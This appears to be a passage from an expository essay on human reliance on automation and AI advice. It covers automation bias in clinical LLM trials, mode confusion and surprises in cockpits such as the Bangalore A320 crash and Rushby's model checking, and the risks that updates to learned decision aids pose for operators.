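Neither the nurses nor the algorithm was better in every case, and the algorithm did badly on some cases that people without AI found easy. The nurses misjudged these easy cases too once they saw the misleading prediction, although separate tests of the nurses and the algorithm would suggest that the nurses would catch the mistakes. Morey and colleagues think this happened because the AI changed how participants assessed the patients, not because participants were lazy or consciously decided to leave the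 work to the machine. Their finding that participants could not reliably recognise wrong predictions fits this view, though ratings of concern are indirect evidence of how participants were thinking.

Almost all the participants were students, and no patient's life depended on their answers. Ten cases also can't show how often a hospital's algorithm would be this misleading. The experiment shows how much a very bad prediction can damage people's judgement, but not how much damage the tool does in a year.

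In the researchers' method, Joint Activity Testing, people work with the AI on difficult cases, including some where the AI performs well, some where it is mediocre and some where it is poor. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists the team's two minimum requirements from the study: evaluate people and AI together, and cover the whole range of AI performance. Evaluators then have to analyze the good and bad cases separately. Morey and colleagues concede that this is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm by itself, and that it takes expertise to plan.

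### How an average can hide the harm

An example with made-up numbers shows why they insist on separate results. Suppose operators at the invented plant handle 1,000 bursts of alarms a year. The aid ranks the alarms well in 950 bursts and badly in 50. Without the aid, operators respond correctly 90% of the time in both groups. With it, they respond correctly 98% of the time when the ranking is good and 30% when it is bad.

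| | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good ranking (950 cases) | 95 | 19 |
| Bad ranking (50 cases) | 5 | 35 |
| All cases | 100 | 54 |

The plant's managers would see errors fall by almost half, because the aid prevents 76 errors in ordinary cases and adds 30 in dangerous ones. Its bad rankings are concentrated among slow leaks, where a missed alarm can be disastrous. The aid does more harm than good if an error in a dangerous case is more than about two and a half times as harmful as an ordinary one. If it is 20 times as harmful, the total harm rises from 195 units to 719.

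Engineers could easily miss this in a trial. A test with 100 bursts of alarms would contain about five bad rankings, and operators without the aid would handle most of those bursts correctly. A few extra errors by operators with the aid would look like chance next to their improvement on the other bursts.

### Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

Researchers can make up for this shortage of bad advice by creating it deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of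 the six recommendations.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases they appeared in, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The loss may have been larger still for physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT. However, both groups had access to AI, so the trial can't show that the misled physicians did worse than they would have done without it. Some of the gap may exist because the error-free advice helped the other group.

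Experience partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

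Advice that is wrong this often, after a perfect start, is a harsh test. People did better in a trial where the errors occurred naturally. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They usually caught these, and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. They often described the fabrications as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, so these may have been easier to spot or less convincing than errors designed to mislead. The cardiologists could also question AMIE, and it corrected itself when they did.

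### False alarms and disuse

People also ignore machines that are right, often for understandable reasons. Suppose one patient in 100 on a ward is deteriorating, and an alert sounds for 90% of these patients and for 10% of the stable ones. Among 1,000 patients, it will sound for nine who are deteriorating and 99 who are not. A nurse who ignores every alert will be right 11 times out of 12, but will miss every patient the alert could have saved. The nurse and the alert's designers can disagree about how accurate it is and both be right, because the nurse is judging how many alerts are false and the designers are judging how many emergencies it catches.

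Researchers call it disuse when people stop using a machine that would help them. Even an accurate model can cause disuse if its alerts come at the wrong time. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* warns that a model that did well on past records may be ineffective or unsafe in a hospital if it interrupts staff or wears them out with alerts.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which people switched off AI teammates. Twenty-three experienced players, in nine teams, chose teammates from 16 AI systems. On one type of question, an AI could answer for the team without asking, and the team lost points for a wrong answer. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One request to mute came immediately after an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

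Muting was mostly sensible, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But the teams struggled to time it. In 73% of cases, they muted an AI later than the ideal point, after it had already lost them points. Muting a useful AI too early was less common, at 18% of cases, but it was a larger mistake, as teams did it almost ten questions before the ideal point on average in a game of 20.

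### When overriding is the bigger mistake

Muting an AI is an all-or-nothing decision, but the tournament also had questions on which the humans answered first, saw answers from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. Teams rejected a right AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. Both rates are low. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, slightly better than if they had always picked the better of their two AIs. However, the organisers had deliberately chosen questions on which humans and AIs had different weaknesses, which makes teamwork look more useful than it would be on ordinary questions.

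Under-reliance does more harm as aids get better. Take yes-or-no decisions again, with an aid that is right 90% of the time. Someone who always accepts its advice scores 90%. Someone who catches all its mistakes will still score below 90% if they also reject more than one in nine of its right recommendations. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, rejecting more than one in 99 is enough to score worse than always accepting.

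This may be why people and machines so often do worse together than the machine would alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and combine 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a similar result for mostly older kinds of AI, with losses in decision tasks and gains where people alone were better than the AI alone.

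Results varied enormously between studies, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular control room. Like overall agreement, they also don't show whether a team did worse than its AI alone because it rejected good advice, or worse than its human member alone because it accepted bad advice.

In the best-known medical example, physicians may have rejected good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the test of the model alone was exploratory and that the trial did not identify why the physicians gained so little.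 Some may have asked poor questions and never seen the good advice. The same review describes another trial, in which GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by 6.5 points on questions about managing patients, though it added about two minutes per case.

In some tasks the human may have little to add. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, nurses predicted whether the patient would be admitted in almost 47,000 emergency visits. They were right 81.6% of the time, a machine-learning model was right 85.4% of the time, and combining the two did not improve on the model. If a nurse's opinion adds no information, overriding the model will make predictions worse on average. But the task was forecasting admissions, where a nurse has no special way to notice the model's rare blunders.

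Ignoring correct advice can also kill people. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned physicians about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without, a difference of about one death per 140 patients. If physicians had dismissed the warnings, their patients would have lost that benefit. Training hospital staff to distrust AI may prevent some commission errors but cause more deaths than it prevents.

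### Warnings, training and a second pair of eyes

Skitka tested whether telling people to check the aid would help in a second experiment, where 144 students used the same simulator alone or in pairs. Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. Others learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

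Only the lesson about errors made students less likely to follow wrong instructions. Those who had it followed 2.6 of the six on average, compared with 3.8 after the ordinary training. The order to verify, the prompt on the screen and the second crew member made no significant difference, and none of the measures reduced omission errors. Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, which makes it less surprising that a 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan.

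Making people answerable for their decisions was similarly disappointing. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

### Do explanations help?

Showing people the machine's reasons might help them tell good advice from bad. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists and 20 cases in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes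 in the advice and counted how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched right and wrong advice. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was correct.

| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and also more accurate than those who saw the list or a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but the table supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice much less often with the reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with a bare diagnosis. They were more accurate than the bare-diagnosis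 group because they accepted more right advice, and partly because the advice was better, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The step-by-step group was still more accurate after a statistical adjustment for this difference. Its rate of following wrong advice is a rough estimate, because only four of the step-by-step diagnoses were wrong.

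The list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others.

Other evidence on explanations is also mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people in studies where the AI gave an explanation, but this is an average, and explanations could still do more harm when the AI is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. An explanation should therefore help most when it points to something the reader can quickly check. The trivia players were more willing to abandon a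 wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But quotations and familiar wording also swayed them, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

Being able to ask an AI questions may matter more than getting an explanation from it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. These people improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself. In a second dataset of 1,621 people, those given fixed advice with explanations and no chance to reply did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. The two datasets involved different people, tasks and AI systems, so something other than conversation may explain the difference. Conversation could also be worse in an emergency, when an operator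 has no time for it.

### Showing confidence

A machine could instead show people how likely it is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on 72 physicians with AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

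This is one of the better results for any remedy, though Qazi and colleagues combined two cues and can't say which worked. The traffic light showed the average rating of three other language models rather than the model's own confidence, so it amounts to a second opinion. Other models may easily recognise an error that a researcher inserted but share the mistakes that a model makes naturally, and a green light on a shared mistake would make the problem worse.

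An advising model's own confidence scores can be nearly useless when people need them most. When the trivia players and their AIs disagreed, choosing the answer by the AI's confidence was little better than chance. The AIs came from different builders, and a 90% confidence score from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have to look at the evidence instead of simply adopting the AI's answer. The trivia teams answered first on every question of the second type, and they rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one. But Gor and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the AI's answers first, so the players may have rarely made this mistake because they were skilled.

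Their results also suggest that deciding first has a drawback. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other AI had the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. They had already committed to an answer, so they treated agreement as confirmation. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic aids in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Deciding first may therefore reduce over-reliance by making people less willing to take any advice, including good advice.

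Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the aid and on how much harm its mistakes can do. It makes more sense for a radiologist who has time to read a scan twice than for the plant operator, who uses the aid because nobody can rank forty alarms in time. The operator could still assess a few critical readings, such as cooling-circuit pressure, before looking at the aid's list.

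## Why does automation surprise the people who supervise it?

To check a machine against other evidence, an operator has to know what the machine is doing, and even an expert can lose track of that. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a near-accident that Degani, who studies automation, had in his own car. On a highway on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to the speed of traffic, about 40 mph. When the rain stopped and traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles, and he forgot about the cruise control. At his exit he lifted his foot to slow down on the ramp, but just below 40 mph the cruise control took over again. The jolt made him lose control of the car as it sped into an intersection that happened to be empty.

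Nothing in the car had broken, but the effect of lifting a foot from the pedal depends on the state of the cruise control. It slows the car when the cruise control is off, but eventually lets the cruise control take over the speed when it is engaged but overridden. These two states are modes, which determine how a machine behaves and how it interprets the operator's inputs. Degani made a mode error, an action that suits the mode the person has in mind but not the mode the machine is in. This led to an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its supervisor did not expect.

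A complex machine has many parts with their own modes, so its full state is the list of modes active at once. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, argued that people get confused because they misidentify the current mode, don't understand how the machine behaves in it, or can't predict what the next mode change will do.

### Mode changes that nobody commanded

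The cruise control took over without any command from the driver at that moment, and modern autopilots often do the same. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that early automatic systems had few modes and changed them only when the operator asked. An airliner's flight management system, which can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude. It also changes mode on its own when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when it needs to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Pilots can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing, if they fail to notice one of these changes.

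A Boeing 737 captain reported in December 2007 that the aircraft was turning to an assigned heading when it hit another aircraft's wake, which switched the flight guidance out of the mode that turns to a chosen heading. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller intervened, when they were about 70 degrees off course. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes this report and one from a DC-9 crew whose first officer knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold while cleaning the controls with a wet wipe.

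Cockpits do display such changes. On many Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around the name of the new mode, but Boeing's researchers found that pilots miss 30% to 40% of the changes. Most missed changes are probably harmless, because the aircraft is doing what the crew wanted anyway. But in a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans also cites, the experimenters triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path, although the display showed every change as usual.

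According to Sarter and Woods, the researcher Earl Wiener used to say that pilots of highly automated aircraft most often ask what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods add a fourth question, "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods had already collected stories of automation surprises from airline pilots and watched pilots train on new aircraft. But pilots can only report problems that they encounter and notice, so the researchers designed a simulated flight to make these problems occur.

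Twenty airline pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours' experience with computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training for the aircraft. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did. Sarter and Woods had planned a series of tasks, failures and questions, called probes, that each tested a particular piece of understanding. Some were routine, such as changing the route. Others tested whether pilots knew how the system worked or which mode it was in. For example, the instructor pulled on the control column during a climb, which changed the mode, and the pilot had to say whether the aircraft would still level off at the chosen altitude.

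Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the common tasks, such as changing a route or building a holding pattern, but more than 14 had difficulty with each of seven other tasks. In the clearest case, pilots were asked just before takeoff how they would abort it at 40 knots. Early in the takeoff roll, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power. Above 64 knots, it stops controlling the levers and the pilot can move them freely. If a pilot pulls them back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, it will push them forward again while the pilot is trying to stop.

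When asked how they would abort a takeoff, 16 of the 20 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. The other four gave the right answer, though one did so only because he thought it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. Of the 16, 13 did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. The other three could describe its behavior correctly when asked, and so would have passed an ordinary written exam, but they hadn't used what they knew. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge.

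Pilots also struggled to leave the automatic approach mode, which they might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots could name all three ways to leave it, seven could name none, and another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't. In a separate test, the simulator lost the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its pointer disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice.

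Seven pilots, five of them trainees, forgot at least once to activate a mode that would pursue a new target they had typed in. Sarter and Woods contrast the automation with a human colleague, who would understand from the new altitude alone that the pilot wanted to go there.

Experience helped with some tasks. None of the experienced pilots had trouble programming an intermediate descent to avoid traffic, while five of the six trainees could not describe how to do it. But airline pilots rarely abort a takeoff at 40 knots, so flying gives them few chances to discover that they would do it wrong. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suspect that earlier surveys understated the problem because pilots were overconfident.

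The study was small, covered one type of aircraft, and used situations chosen because they were expected to cause trouble. The pilots also described how they would abort the takeoff rather than actually doing it, and some might have reacted correctly if they had felt the levers move. The study therefore can't show how often pilots make these mistakes on real flights. But it shows that pilots who handle a system well every day can be seriously wrong about how it works.

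### Bangalore, 1990

On February 14, 1990, an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 approached Bangalore in clear weather and hit a golf course about half a mile short of the runway. Of the 146 people aboard, 92 died. The engines and flight controls had worked normally. According to the FAA case study *Airbus A320-231*, the pilot in the left seat was flying by hand, on the first of ten flights he needed to qualify as captain. The pilot supervising him set the targets for the automation.

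For most of the final approach, the automatic thrust system varied engine power to hold 132 knots. In another mode, idle open descent, the engines stay at idle and the aircraft holds its speed by pitching down. Airliners routinely use this mode to descend from cruising height. But it holds the speed only if the autopilot or the pilot follows the guidance on how far to pitch down. A pilot who is aiming at a runway and wants to descend less steeply will raise the nose, and the aircraft will slow down.

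Pilots usually enter idle open descent by dialling a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. But according to Sarter and Woods, if the aircraft is already levelling off at an altitude the crew selected earlier, dialling a lower one enters the mode without the pull. In vertical speed mode, the same turn of the knob changes only the altitude at which the aircraft will level off.

Thirty-eight seconds before impact, the A320 began to level off, probably because the supervising pilot had earlier set an altitude of 3,300 feet. Three seconds later, the flying pilot asked for a descent rate of 700 feet per minute. The court of inquiry thought it most likely that his colleague turned the altitude knob to 700 feet instead of turning the nearby vertical speed knob. If so, the timing mattered, because the same mistake five seconds earlier would have left the engines holding the aircraft's speed.

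| Seconds before impact | Speed in knots | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38 | 136 | The aircraft begins to level off |
| 35 | | The mode changes and the engines go to idle |
| 24 | 125 | The supervising pilot says that they are in idle open descent |
| 23 | | The flying pilot switches off his flight director |
| 17 | | The supervising pilot remarks that his own is still on |
| 14 | 118 | An automatic voice calls out 200 feet |
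| 7 | 106 | The flying pilot says "Hey, we are going down" and pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 0 | 113 | The aircraft hits the golf course |

A flight director shows the pilot how to steer. If both pilots had switched theirs off, the engines would have gone back to holding the speed, but switching off just one changed only that pilot's display. The crew could also have pushed the thrust levers forward. The engines needed about eight seconds to reach full power, and the inquiry concluded that the aircraft would have survived if the crew had pushed the levers forward about nine seconds before impact.

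Sarter and Woods use the crash as an example of a crew missing a mode change, and write that the pilots discovered it ten seconds before impact. But on the cockpit recording, the supervising pilot named the mode correctly 24 seconds before impact. For the next 17 seconds, neither pilot mentioned the speed or touched the levers. The Indian government thought the pilots had probably stopped watching their speed because they were trying to find out why the aircraft was in that mode. If that is right, they died more because they were trying to explain the unexpected mode than because they failed to notice it.

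How much blame the design deserves is disputed. *Indian Airlines Accident Report* (India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, 2022) includes both the court's findings and the government's comments. The court noted that no warning sounds when the thrust goes to idle on an approach, that the display shows this dangerous mode in green, and that the thrust levers stay still when the power changes, so pilots can't see or feel the change. The ministry passed the last two points to Airbus, but added that a conference of A320 operators had supported the fixed levers. The court also called the aircraft's low-speed display excellent. A confusing knob may explain how the crew got into the wrong mode, but not why they didn't react when their screens showed the speed falling for 20 seconds.

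### Comparing the machine with the pilot's idea of it

Designers could find some surprises before anyone flies the aircraft by using state machines, which list the states a system can be in and the rules for how each event moves it from one to another. Degani and his colleagues described the machine, its controls and displays, the person's task and the surroundings this way, so that a change in one could trigger changes in the others. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, wrote a second state machine for the pilot's mental model and had a computer run it alongside the autopilot's.

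The machine is in state *m*, and the person's mental model of it is in state *u*. Every event, such as pressing a button or reaching an altitude, updates each state by its own rules. The machine will do *p(m)*, and the person expects it to do *q(u)*. The computer starts from the initial pair of states and tries every possible sequence of events, looking for one that makes *p(m)* and *q(u)* differ. If it finds one, it prints that sequence.

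Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain set this as the limit, which armed the autopilot to stop there. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched to a capture mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the capture mode, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

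The limit had armed, but the autopilot disarms it when entering capture mode, because that mode is meant to stop the climb instead. If the pilot then changes how the aircraft climbs, nothing is left to stop the climb.

| Event | Autopilot mode | Is the limit armed? | Will the aircraft stop at 5,000 feet? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pilot sets the limit and climbs | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
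| The aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot changes the climb rate | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

Rushby's simplified autopilot has four pitch modes and a limit that is either armed or not, which makes eight states. The pilot's model has two states, since the pilot either expects the aircraft to stop or doesn't, so there are 16 pairs of autopilot and pilot states. The pilot is wrong in half of them, and the three events in the table are enough to reach one of these. The pilot's model leaves out the capture mode, and this omission does no harm until the third event. Leaving details out of a mental model is usually a good idea, and a comparison like this can show which omissions are dangerous.

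The designers could fix the problem by keeping the limit armed until the aircraft has levelled off. Changing the climb rate would then be safe. But if the pilot cancelled the limit while the aircraft was in capture mode, the aircraft would level off when the pilot expected it to keep climbing. In Rushby's simplified model, the fix still leaves this less dangerous surprise, and the designers would have to run the comparison again after each change.

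The captain's remark also shows why people don't always learn from surprises. He thought he had failed to arm the limit, which fitted his understanding of the autopilot, so he had no reason to revise that understanding. The only sign of the real cause was that the word "ALT" had vanished from a small window, much like the glideslope pointer in Sarter and Woods's simulator. Watching the display more carefully would not have helped him, because nobody can respond to a mode change within a tenth of a second.

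Rushby acknowledges that analysts cannot observe a pilot's mental model, so they have to guess a plausible one, for example from training materials. They also have to simplify the machine until a computer can search all of its states. A search that finds no disagreement rules out surprises only for that mental model and that simplified machine. Simulator trials with test pilots are more realistic but can cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences, so Rushby recommends using both methods. Engineers at NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins later applied similar methods to a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet. According to Rosenkrans, they found hidden modes and inputs that the system ignored.

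Andre and Degani found that the switches on Degani's cruise control looked the same whether the system was on but leaving the driver in full control, or engaged and waiting for the speed to fall to 40. Even a driver who knew the design perfectly could not predict what the car would do when they lifted their foot off the accelerator, unless they remembered what they had last done. An indicator light would have helped more than a better manual. Designers should therefore also check whether any two states that look the same to the user respond differently to the same action.

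### Wrong about the machine, or wrong about the world

A well-known recent case of pilots with a wrong mental model involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too large an angle between the nose and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two aircraft made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the first crew's mental model could not have included it.

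*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) says that Boeing's MCAS automation "crashed two airplanes" because it would not defer to the pilots. This explanation omits the faulty sensors and the pair of switches pilots could use to disable MCAS if they recognised the problem. The second crew knew more because Boeing had issued a bulletin after the first crash. They used the switches but could not move the heavy trim wheel by hand at high speed, and apparently switched the electric trim back on. Their accurate mental model was not enough because the controls gave them so little power to act on it.

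In other accidents, the crew's most damaging mistake is about the outside world, such as their ship's position. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed without correcting for wind and current. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than a day. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course, and nobody was hurt.

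A mode change started this, and the receiver displayed the letters "DR" in small type. By the second evening, the main problem was that the officers were wrong about where the ship was. They interpreted what they saw to fit the position on the screen, and one of them mistook a radar echo for a buoy he expected at that point. People often describe such cases as a loss of situation awareness.

These mistakes call for different remedies. The officers could have discovered that they were off course without understanding the receiver, by comparing its position with that of the ship's other radio navigation system, which did not depend on the loose cable. The pilots of the first 737 MAX could already see from the horizon that the nose was going down, but they needed to know which machine was doing it and how to stop it.

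### What the other party knows or intends

People who work together also have to keep track of what each other knows and plans to do. At Bangalore, the flying pilot asked his colleague to set 6,000 feet, the altitude the aircraft would climb to if it had to abandon the landing. His colleague asked whether he wanted vertical speed instead, and the flying pilot said yes. He asked for 6,000 feet again while his colleague was talking to the control tower, and got no answer. If his colleague had set the altitude either time, the aircraft could not have entered idle open descent below 6,000 feet. Neither pilot seems to have realised that it still had not been set.

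*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich, Bradshaw and Woods, 2005) defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties to a joint activity share and can rely on each other to share. Common ground lets people leave most things unsaid. It decays when only one party sees an event, so people keep repairing it by repeating instructions, asking questions and announcing what they are about to do. Klein and colleagues think coordination also requires the parties to be able to predict and direct each other, and to commit to keeping the joint work going, which includes warning the others when they can no longer do their part.

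Most automation does little to repair misunderstandings with its operators. If a pilot enters a new altitude but forgets to activate a mode, a human colleague would probably ask about it, but the flight management system keeps following the old target. Software that accepts questions in ordinary language could do better, but its fluent answers may also lead people to assume more common ground than exists.

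Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, offer a scheme for classifying the gaps between two people's mental models. It has four types, which could apply to the invented reactor and its AI aid as follows:

- **A false belief** conflicts with established facts, like the operator's belief that a low-ranked alarm can wait.
- **An omission** is something one party knows and the other doesn't. The controller's data show that the pump has been speeding up for ten minutes, but the operator doesn't know this.
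- **A contradiction** arises when one party believes something and the other believes the opposite. The aid's data might list a backup pump as ready while the operator thinks it is out for repair.
- **An unsupported belief** is one that nothing available confirms or refutes, such as an operator's hunch that the leak is near a particular valve.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tested the scheme on 20 pairs of people playing a video game. One player had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, and the other had strong binoculars but no descriptions. Each pair played four eight-minute rounds, and a language model found 1,447 discrepancies in the transcripts. Most were omissions, and false and unsupported beliefs were rare. The average number in a pair's first three rounds predicted the number in its fourth fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that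 this may mean only that some pairs always have more discrepancies than others.

The evidence that these discrepancies hurt performance is weak. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz compared the scores of only two pairs; the pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 and the other scored 5. The game also almost guaranteed omissions by giving each player different information. Many omissions are harmless or even useful, because people divide work so that nobody has to know everything. No machine took part as a teammate. The scheme is most useful as a vocabulary. It can help an investigator replace a vague statement, such as "the crew and the automation had different mental models", with a specific finding that a designer could fix, such as that the aid's data were right but the operator never received them.

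### Systems that learn

Almost all of this research is about machines that follow rules people wrote. Some of it applies directly to learned systems, because engineers usually embed them in ordinary software that has modes. In BlueCruise, for example, the cruise control responded differently to stopped cars when the driver's own car was going faster than 65 mph.

But a learned model may behave differently in different kinds of cases without having modes that anyone could list. Suppose the plant's alarm aid learned its rankings from past records, and it ranks leaks badly whenever two pumps restart within a minute of each other. If its designers don't know this, they can't display a label for it. They also can't use Rushby's search to find it, because the search requires a list of rules that doesn't exist for this aid.

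Researchers can still compare the person's expectations with the machine's behaviour by sampling. They can show operators a burst of alarms, ask which ones the aid will put on the main screen, and then run the aid. This tests the mental model directly but gives a weaker guarantee than a complete search. If operators predict the aid correctly in all 300 randomly chosen cases, they could still be wrong in up to about 1% of cases (at 95% confidence). Some of those cases would soon arise in a busy plant, and the most dangerous situations may be too rare to appear in a random sample.

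Some learned systems also give different outputs when they run twice on the same input. Degani's cruise control was similarly unpredictable to the driver, but a dashboard light would have fixed that, because the car was in a definite state that the driver couldn't see. A system that picks its outputs partly at random has no hidden state to display. The designers could remove the randomness, which is probably worth doing for an alarm aid, but two almost identical bursts of alarms could still get very different rankings. Otherwise, an operator can at best learn how often the aid gets each kind of case right.

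Updates cause a different problem. Suppose the aid ranks 50 of every 1,000 bursts badly, all of them slow leaks, and operators have learned to check slow leaks themselves. They catch 80% of these bad rankings and miss ten. An update then reduces the bad rankings to 30, of which ten are slow leaks and 20 involve valves that the old version handled well. The operators still catch 80% of the bad rankings for slow leaks, so they miss two. But they have no reason to distrust the aid about valves, so they catch only 30% of those and miss 14. The aid now makes 40% fewer mistakes, yet the number that get past the operators has risen from ten to 16. The operators would presumably adapt in time if someone told them about the valves. Otherwise they would have to learn from the mistakes they missed, which could be fatal.

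This example suggests that whoever updates an aid should count new kinds of error separately from old ones and tell operators about the new ones before they rely on the new version. Pilots face a milder version of this problem when they move to a new aircraft, but they get weeks of training, and the old aircraft doesn't change overnight.

### Making machines easier to supervise

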